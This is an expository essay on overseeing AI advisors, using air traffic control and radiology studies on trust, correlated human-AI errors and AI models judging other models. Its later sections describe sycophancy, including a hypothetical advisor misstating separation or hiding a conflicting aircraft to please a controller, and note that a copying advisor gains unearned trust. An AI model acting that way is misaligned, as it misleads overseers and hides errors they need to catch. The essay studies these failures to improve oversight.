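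The system predicted the common answer from choices that other people had made without help. It then compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 put the differences into words. It used one model of the average person for everyone, so it needed no data about individual participants.

Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with their assigned form of help and five more alone. Contrastive explanations helped people learn the task. Those who had seen them answered 47% of the final five correctly, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% after no AI help. While the AI was helping, however, people were no more accurate with contrastive explanations (56%) than with ordinary ones (58%), and the difference was not significant.

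It is less clear that predicting the person's answer caused the benefit. When the system compared its suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise instead, participants scored 41% in the final tasks, compared with 47% when it used the predicted answer, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the benefit may come from comparing any two reasonable options. In another version, participants gave their own answer first and the explanation then addressed it. They learned about as much, but felt less competent and less free to choose.

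Contrastive explanations did not help people reject bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time with either type of explanation. Some may have given that answer without the AI, because the researchers had made its wrong suggestions the mistakes people were most likely to make anyway. But the advice did mislead people, who were right on only 14% of these tasks with AI help, compared with 29% without it.

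For the crossing of A and B, a contrastive explanation might read: "You would probably send A behind B. Turning both aircraft 5 degrees saves 0.7 miles but requires a second instruction." A controller could weigh that in a few seconds. The explanation would not reveal a third aircraft that both the controller and the advisor had overlooked, because it covers only the differences between their solutions.

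## Is it a mistake to trust an advisor less when it disagrees?

A controller who receives an unfamiliar advisory learns that the advisor disagrees with them, but not which of them is wrong or whether both solutions are good. People usually trust the advisor less after such a disagreement. Whether that is reasonable depends mainly on how often they are right themselves.

Trust calibration is how closely an overseer's reliance on an advisor tracks how often the advisor is right. An overseer can over-rely on an advisor by following advice they should have rejected, or under-rely on it by rejecting advice they should have followed. Researchers who study automation call these errors misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, warn that misuse can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, write that disuse can also compromise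 safety.

The right acceptance rate depends on how good the advisories are. Accepting 95% of them would be reckless if a third were bad. The Shannon controllers' rejections of their colleagues' solutions don't show under-reliance, because nobody measured whether those solutions were as good as the alternatives. Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of trust, since some Swedish controllers accepted advisories they disagreed with.

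### The weight people give to distant advice

Psychologists can measure reliance more finely when the advice is a number. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with another student's estimate beside their own, and could revise their answer. Yaniv calculated how far they moved:

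weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first answered 1905, saw advice of 1830 and settled on 1890 gave the advice a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

The average weight was 0.27, although the advisors were about as accurate as the students and the students earned a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44, so the students relied on the advice too little. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have removed only another one to three years.

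Yaniv then tested whether distance mattered. For 48 other students, a computer chose advice from a pool of real estimates that was, on average, about 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's own answer. Yaniv split the students in half by the accuracy of their first answers.

| Students | Weight of near advice | Weight of intermediate advice | Weight of far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
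| Less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Only the more accurate students gave less weight to advice that was farther from their own answer. Yaniv suggests that they were used to being nearly right, so they took a distant estimate as a sign that the advisor was wrong. Students who were mostly guessing had less reason to draw that conclusion. In another experiment, with 76 students, the computer made up the advice by moving each student's answer 15 to 75 years earlier or later. This time the weight fell with distance in both halves, from 0.31 to 0.23 among the more accurate students and from 0.38 to 0.30 among the others.

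It makes sense for people who know the subject to give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate. They may reduce the weight by the wrong amount, but the experiments can't settle that, because Yaniv calculated the best weight only for the study that did not sort advice by distance. The weight may also not decline steadily with distance. Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, concluded that people's use of advice depends on its distance in a more complex way than earlier researchers had assumed.

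Advice close to a person's own estimate also affects their confidence, which the weight doesn't measure. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis, reviews evidence that such advice makes people more confident even when they barely change their estimate, and that this effect disappears as the advice moves farther away. An advisor that copies its overseer could therefore make the overseer more confident in a decision without changing it.

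People may give more weight to advice from an AI than Yaniv's students gave to advice from each other. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the fitted weight on advice from a workplace AI was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). This figure is not directly comparable with Yaniv's, because the method used to estimate it gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the person's first forecast. That makes the high weight more striking, since Yaniv's more accurate students moved least in such cases.

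### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Overseers who never learn whether an advisor was right have to judge it some other way, such as by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people do this. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

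In the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had felt confident and given the same answer. That majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. Lu and Yin assigned each worker one of three models. Each model was right in 14 cases, but one gave the majority answer every time, one gave it in 14 cases and one in eight. The model that always gave the majority answer was in effect a copy of the typical worker, and it repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The model that gave it least often got those six cases right but got six others wrong.

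All the workers then faced the same ten harder cases with the same advice. Those who had seen more agreement earlier were more likely to switch to the model's answer when it differed from theirs, whether the model was right or wrong. They also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable. The difference between the groups that had seen the most and the least agreement was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Workers were more willing to rely on a model that had corrected none of the majority's mistakes than on an equally accurate one that had corrected all of them.

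When Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people, they revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. People relied more on the 80% accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall. If anything, people relied slightly less on the accurate model when it had often agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that people began to doubt themselves when they had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be 80% accurate.

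In a third experiment, disagreements in which people felt confident reduced their reliance on a model if they had also been confident when they agreed with it. If they had been unsure when they agreed, these disagreements made no significant difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts them on something they do know.

Agreement can persuade people even when it is only between an advisor's own assessments. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who could see the separate assessments followed the AI more when the two agreed, but did not follow it less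 when they conflicted.

### What agreement can reveal

Trusting an advisor less when it disagrees is not irrational in itself. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) argues that a person who reasons correctly but is unsure how good a news source is will think better of it when its reports fit what they already expected. If the person's expectations are usually right, a good source will usually match them.

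Suppose an overseer picks the correct one of two options 80% of the time. A good advisor is right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, and the overseer initially thinks the advisor is equally likely to be good or poor. Suppose also that the advisor's errors are independent of the overseer's, so the advisor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the overseer is.

They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the overseer is right with probability h and the advisor with probability q, the chance of agreement is

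hq + (1 − h)(1 − q)

For the good advisor this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and for the poor one it is 0.50. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, then gives the probability that the advisor is good:

- after agreement: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%
- after disagreement: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%

The overseer is therefore right to trust the advisor less after a disagreement. When they disagree, the overseer's answer has a 63% chance of being correct, so it is still a better choice than the advisor's.

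All of this depends on the overseer's accuracy, h. The expression above equals (1 − h) + (2h − 1)q, so a change in the advisor's accuracy, q, changes the chance of agreement by 2h − 1 times as much. When h is 0.5, the advisor's accuracy has no effect on the chance of agreement.

| Overseer is right | Chance that the advisor is good after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 62% | 26% |
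| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | 54% |

When an overseer is right half the time, the advisor's agreement is no evidence that the advisor is right. An overseer who is right 40% of the time, as people may be on questions that invite a particular mistake, should trust the advisor *more* when it disagrees. But such overseers seldom know that they are usually wrong. In Lu and Yin's six misleading cases, most people were wrong and confident, which is when they would be most inclined to trust the model less for disagreeing.

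If the overseer already knows that the advisor is right 90% of the time, a disagreement should make them doubt their own answer, because the advisor will be right in 69% of such cases. Lu and Yin suspected this kind of self-doubt in people who had learned that a model that disagreed with them was accurate.

The calculation assumes there is one correct answer, which is often false in air traffic control. If a conflict has four equally good solutions and two excellent controllers each pick one at random, they will agree only a quarter of the time. A controller who lost trust in the other after each disagreement would be making a mistake. For the crossing of aircraft A and B, a proposal to turn both aircraft slightly is therefore weak evidence against the advisor, even if the controller would never have chosen it. A proposal that leaves the aircraft on course to lose separation is strong evidence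 against the advisor, but the controller can see the problem on the display without comparing the proposal with their own solution.

People may even seek out disagreement when there is no correct answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors responding to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person valued less. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option, for instance by telling someone who valued family to take the promotion because the extra income would support their children.

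When deciding whom to ask, people chose the third advisor in 40% of cases, about eight to ten percentage points more than either of the others. In the terms used for air traffic advice, they preferred a process match without a product match. However, the "opposite" option was opposite only to the one implied by a questionnaire about values, so some people may have agreed with it. The preference also weakened when the researchers asked which advisor people would use for new tasks. People may welcome a different view when they are free to ignore it, but may still want an advisor that shares their conclusions when it will act for them.

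### The trust that a copy gains

The reasoning about agreement fails when the advisor's answers depend on the overseer's. An advisor that always gives the answer the overseer would have given is right 80% of the time, because the overseer is, and it can't correct any of the overseer's mistakes. But an overseer who treats its answers as independent will count each agreement in its favour, and after ten in a row will be 98% sure that it is the good advisor. That is more trust than the real good advisor would probably earn, since it would most likely agree eight times out of ten, which would leave the overseer 86% sure.

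An overseer who considered the possibility of a copy would reach a very different conclusion. If a good advisor, a poor one and a copy are equally likely at first, ten straight agreements make it about 95% likely that the advisor is the copy. Even a perfect independent advisor would agree with this overseer only 80% of the time, and would have about a 1% chance of agreeing 20 times in a row. Unbroken agreement with someone who makes mistakes is therefore a warning sign. (It also gives an advisor that benefits from the overseer's trust a reason to agree.)

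Designers who started with familiar advice to build trust would be relying on the overseer not to reason this way. Telling overseers how an advisor produces its answers would let them judge how much weight to give its agreement.

Weaker dependence causes a milder version of the same problem. A model trained on the recorded decisions of a controller's colleagues will share some of their habits, and so will the controller. Some of the agreement between the model and the controller then reflects common training, and the controller can't easily tell how much.

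### Feedback on outcomes

The direct remedy is to find out whether the advice was right. In the example with the 80% accurate overseer, one correct answer raises the chance that the advisor is good from 50% to 64%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 17%. If the advisor is good, learning whether one answer was right gives, on average, about as much evidence of this as seeing whether the advisor and overseer agree in three cases. For an overseer who is right only 60% of the time, it gives as much evidence as nearly 30 such cases. Feedback is most valuable to weak overseers because they learn least from comparing the advice with their own answers.

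Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects trust in language models. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

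When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed models with a perfect record 67% of the time and models that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no sign that people could tell the two kinds of model apart. Feedback worked mainly by reducing trust, since people relied heavily on the models at first and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors.

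People did so badly without feedback partly because the questions were hard. Students in a pilot study got only 47% of them right, so a model that is always right would agree with a typical student 47% of the time, and one that is always wrong would agree 53% of the time. Counting agreements would have given people almost no help, and slightly favoured the wrong model. The models could also argue at length, but this evidently didn't reveal which ones were wrong.

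Using a model of news media, Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly predict that outlets will slant their reports less towards readers' beliefs when readers receive independent evidence of what happened. The evidence has to be independent of the overseer's opinion as well as the advisor's. If a controller's supervisor marks an advisory as wrong because experienced controllers wouldn't have done it that way, that feedback is another measure of agreement.

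Many overseers get little of the kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues provided. Lu and Yin mention college admissions and long-term investments, where years may pass before anyone can judge a recommendation. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that an advisor causes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 advisories, an overseer would need to see about 30,000 advisories without one. At 50 advisories a shift, that would take 600 shifts, and a software update could make much of the record irrelevant.

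Even quick feedback may not distinguish good advice from mediocre advice. Aircraft A and B pass safely whether the controller accepts the small turn for both or sends A behind B instead. The controller won't see the 0.7 nautical miles saved or lost unless somebody calculates it.

People usually don't find out how advice they rejected would have turned out. A college that turns down a student doesn't learn how the student would have done, and a controller who refuses an advisory doesn't see how it would have worked. An overseer who trusts an advisor too much may therefore correct this when accepted advice goes visibly wrong, but one who trusts it too little can continue indefinitely, because the more they discount advice that differs from their own view, the less they learn about whether they should.

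Designers can fill some of this gap by testing the advisor on recorded cases, including advisories that overseers rejected, and publishing the results. In Lu and Yin's experiment, a single accuracy figure was enough to stop earlier agreement from dominating people's judgments. But an advisor whose true accuracy is 70% has almost a one-in-four chance of scoring 80% or better on 20 cases, so a short test can mislead overseers too. The test cases also need to include the unusual situations in which the overseer is weakest, such as thunderstorms, because a high score on routine conflicts is little evidence of how good the advisor's proposals will be in those situations.

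## Which kind of advisor leaves fewer errors uncaught?

Suppose a controller plans to send aircraft A behind aircraft B and wants to know whether A's new path is clear of all other traffic. This question has one right answer. If only the controller or only the advisor gets it wrong, their disagreement can expose the mistake. But if both overlook the same third aircraft, as in the earlier example, they agree and the mistake stays hidden.

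The number of uncaught errors therefore depends on the advisor's accuracy, on whether the advisor and the overseer are wrong about the same cases, and on how well the overseer settles their disagreements.

### Counting shared errors

If the advisor and the overseer are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Exactly one is wrong in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and because the question has only two answers, these are the cases in which they disagree.

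Correlated errors fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If the correlation is ρ, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the two are always wrong together, the chance that both are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4% of cases and they disagree in only 7.2%. The last column below assumes the overseer settles three-quarters of the disagreements correctly.

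| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagree | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

A perfect copy of the overseer belongs in the bottom row, since it never disagrees with them and so removes none of their errors. A model of the overseer's usual practice would do somewhat better, because it could expose a mistake they made when tired.

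An overseer who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would end up with a 10% error rate whatever the correlation. An overseer who does better than chance leaves fewer errors with the independent advisor. Kirwan and Flynn argue that familiar advice is easier to check, but that doesn't easily reverse this result. With a correlation of 0.6, an overseer who settled every disagreement correctly would still have a 6.4% error rate, which they could match with the independent advisor by settling only 70% of disagreements correctly.

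### An advisor that is nearly always right

The calculation changes when the AI is much more accurate than the overseer. Let the AI be wrong in 1% of cases and the overseer in 20%, again independently. In 1,000 cases, on average:

- both are right in 792
- only the overseer is wrong in 198
- only the AI is wrong in 8
- both are wrong in 2

The overseer and the AI disagree in 206 cases, and the AI is right in 198 (96%) of them. An overseer who always overrides the AI makes 200 errors, as many as without it. One who always defers to the AI makes only 10 errors but catches none of the AI's. A perfect copy of the overseer would leave all 200 errors uncaught.

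The AI exposes 198 of the overseer's 200 mistakes, so it is an excellent check on the overseer. But when the two disagree, the overseer is wrong about 25 times as often as right, so the disagreement is poor evidence that the AI has made a mistake.

To do better than always deferring, the overseer needs extra evidence that identifies the 8 disagreements in which the AI is wrong. Suppose a test flags a fraction H of the AI's wrong answers among the disagreements and a fraction F of its right ones. Overriding the AI on every flagged answer corrects 8H errors and creates 198F new ones, so it helps only if H is more than about 25 times F. A test that flagged half of the AI's errors would have to flag less than about 2% of its correct answers.

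A controller might get such evidence from a pilot's radio message that the AI didn't receive, or from a display that projects A's path independently of the AI. Methods for making an AI's reasoning checkable could also provide it. The overseer's confidence helps only if it identifies cases in which they are wrong less than 1% of the time.

### How well people settle disagreements

Experiments suggest that people seldom have evidence this good, or don't use it well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

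The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

In two tasks from one research group, the AI was 73% accurate. People classified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If human and AI errors had been independent, settling every disagreement correctly would have given about 95% accuracy on the birds and 88% on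 the reviews.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update on generative AI by the same researchers, used AI agents to search the literature and extract the results. It found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither meta-analysis measured whether people and AI made the same mistakes, so they show how well people use an advisor but not whether one that mimicked their reasoning would serve them better.

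*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only weakly. On these averages, the advice raised their accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, while always switching would have raised it by 8.

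Berger and colleagues propose that the AI and a person answer separately, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On the pooled averages, though, it was no more accurate than always following the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time, which suggests people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

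### Evidence counted twice

An overseer may also misuse advice because they don't realise how much of it is based on what they have already seen. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

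Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 when the correct weight would be 1, while giving their own evidence 0.88. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image.

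To see why this second mistake matters, suppose 10% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will raise their estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, so the radiologist should probably lower their estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

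Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That might improve the average diagnosis, but nobody would check the AI on the cases it handled. The study defined accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgment of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. If the AI had found something that the specialists missed, the finding would have counted as an error.

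Advice can also strengthen a mistake the overseer has already made. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers selected cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points.

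| AI's estimate | Weight of AI's estimate in the final answer | Weight of expert's first estimate | Expert's confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the same direction, within 15 points of the expert's | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points from the expert's | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

The experts relied more on the AI and felt more confident when it made the same mistake they did. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI overall, but it also made it matter less how close the AI's estimate was to their own.

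The selection of cases may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers left out every case in which the expert ended up close to the truth, including those in which good advice had corrected a bad first estimate. It is also rational to feel surer after a second opinion agrees, as the Bayesian account of trust showed, unless the two opinions share a cause.

### How much errors overlap in practice

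Human and AI errors overlap, but apparently less than the errors of two AI models do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between humans and AI, and 0.60 between the AI models Sonnet and Gemini.

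The human groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Even so, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%, much better than either alone.

Help from the AI seemed to reduce this potential. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, so a designer looking only at that figure would have missed the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't show that the help caused the drop. They also chose tasks on which AI models did fairly badly, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

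An advisor that receives the overseer's answer before giving its own can behave like a copy of the overseer, even if nobody designed it as one. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which clinicians and an AI worked together on diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that in a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial, the AI gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

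Asking for both answers separately prevents this but does not guarantee independent errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently developed versions of a program. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are harder than others, just as a third aircraft on the edge of the screen is easier for anyone to miss.

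Telling an AI to think differently from people may not help much either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were positively correlated in forecasting experiments. Prompting the AI to argue against people's reasoning or use different information did not reliably remove the correlation.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how often the AI and the clinician are both wrong on the hospital's own cases before adopting the AI. In their worked example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71%. If both are wrong in 1.5%, the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. Shared errors are rare, so a hospital needs a large audit to be confident that the overlap is no more than 1.2 times the chance level. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000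 cases would establish this only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time.

### When the overseer is also an AI

The same problem arises when companies use one AI model to check another, as they increasingly do. An AI overseer that resembles the model it judges may approve that model's mistakes because it would have made them too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would lead one to expect. In its simplest form, the measure is

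(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree in 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they agree in 92.8%, as they would with an error correlation of 0.6, the measure is also 0.6. Goel and colleagues refined it so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

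The researchers then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because the similar models were often better, but similarity and marks still had a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

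Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when different companies had developed the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. Both studies used models that are well over a year old. Goel and colleagues tested similarity only on multiple-choice questions and didn't show that it caused the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

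More recent evidence suggests that models still tend to share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

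A panel of similar models can also mislead a human overseer, who may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that a single dissenting AI partly relieved the pressure to conform, and people more often kept a correct first answer.

### The cost of disagreement

One argument for an advisor that copies the overseer is that disagreements take time to resolve. In the example with 10% error rates, the independent advisor disagrees with the overseer in 180 of 1,000 cases, while the advisor whose errors have a 0.6 correlation with the overseer's disagrees in 72. If each disagreement takes a minute and the overseer resolves 75% of them correctly, the independent advisor takes 108 more minutes and prevents 27 more errors, or one every four minutes. Four minutes is well worth spending to avoid a missed cancer or a collision, but far too long to spend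 on a choice that saves five seconds of flying.

In this example, every four disagreements prevent one error on average, whichever advisor is used. So the copy saves time only by removing disagreements that are as useful as the ones that remain.

A more serious worry is that overseers who face too many disagreements will stop paying attention. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens with alarms. Designers set thresholds low to avoid missing anything dangerous, so most alarms are false, and people respond more slowly or not at all. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and some hospital staff ignored or switched off alarms. The evidence for drivers is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites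 simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which their frequency made little difference.

Fatigue could in principle reverse the advantage of independent errors. Suppose the overseer disagrees less often with the correlated advisor and so settles 90% of those disagreements correctly, which leaves an error rate of 7.1%. The independent advisor would then be worse only if its more frequent disagreements tired the overseer so much that they settled fewer than 66% correctly. That is a large drop, but the studies of ignored alarms make it conceivable.

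When the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the overseer is wrong in 96% of their disagreements. The risk depends on how the overseer interprets those disagreements. An overseer whose job is to catch the AI's errors, and who treats each disagreement as a sign of one, will usually get a false alarm and may well stop looking. An AI that copied the overseer would prevent these false alarms, but it would also withhold the 198 corrections.

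Designers can reduce the number of disagreements without making the advisor's errors more like the overseer's. Many disagreements in air traffic control are between two safe solutions, and the yes-or-no arithmetic doesn't apply to them. An advisor could show its alternative only if the controller's choice would lead to a loss of separation or add more than, say, five miles to the route. But if the advisor decides which disagreements matter, it may suppress a warning because of the very error the controller needed to catch. A separate system should therefore check for loss of separation.

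## Does training on approval teach an AI to echo its overseer?

An advisor and its overseer may share errors because some cases are hard for both. Approval training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can add another cause. If raters favor answers that fit their existing beliefs, the model may learn their mistakes along with their knowledge. The result would be sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

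### Where conformance turns into sycophancy

Matching an overseer's style is not sycophantic in itself. Suppose a controller likes to send aircraft A behind aircraft B. An advisor that proposes turning A right by 10 degrees picks the sound solution that this controller prefers. This adds 0.7 nautical miles compared with a small turn for both aircraft, but the advisor makes no false claim.

Now suppose the controller asks whether this is the shortest solution, and the advisor says yes because saying yes has pleased controllers before. Or suppose A's new path will take it within 3 nautical miles of a third aircraft, and the advisor reports that the path is clear. In both cases the advisor proposes the same turn as before, but it has adjusted a claim about distance or safety to suit the overseer.

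Designers can test an advisor for sycophancy by showing it the same traffic with different controllers. A conformal advisor may propose different manoeuvres to two controllers with different habits, but for any given manoeuvre it should give both the same predicted separation, extra distance and warnings. If it predicts a 4-mile gap behind B for one controller but a 6-mile gap for another who prefers to go behind, it is sycophantic.

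Omissions are harder to classify. Few controllers would mind an advisor that never mentioned the 0.7 miles, but failing to mention the third aircraft could be fatal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement. An AI that endorses a claim, a preference or a person's view of themselves is sycophantic only if the situation calls for a correction or a qualification. Leaving out a relevant concern can count as endorsement.

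### Prendergast's yes men

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed how employees can have a reason to agree with a manager even when the manager wants accurate information. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model.

A manager needs to know some quantity X, such as the smallest turn that keeps A clear of B. An employee investigates and forms an estimate, S, which is more accurate the harder the employee works. The manager has a less accurate estimate, M. The manager wants to reward hard work, but nobody will ever learn the true value of X, so the manager can only compare the employee's report with M and pay more when the two are close.

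This works well if the employee has no idea what M is. Both estimates cluster around X, so the employee's best chance of coming close to M is to investigate carefully and report the result honestly.

The trouble starts when the employee can guess what the manager thinks. For illustration, suppose S is typically off by 1 degree and M by 2 degrees, and the employee's guess at M, called H, is typically off by 1 degree. The employee's investigation gives 10 degrees, but the manager seems to expect 13. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the employee should combine the two numbers as follows:

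- to come as close as possible to X: 5/6 of S + 1/6 of H = 10.5 degrees
- to come as close as possible to M: 1/6 of S + 5/6 of H = 12.5 degrees

The pay scheme rewards the second answer. An employee who follows it gives the investigation only a sixth of the weight, and the resulting report is typically off by about 1.9 degrees. The manager's own estimate was off by 2, so the investigation adds almost nothing. A better guess reduces the investigation's weight further, to about 5% if H is typically off by only half a degree.

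Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without this kind of performance pay, because an employee whose pay doesn't depend on the report has no reason to distort it. However, the employee also has less reason to work hard.

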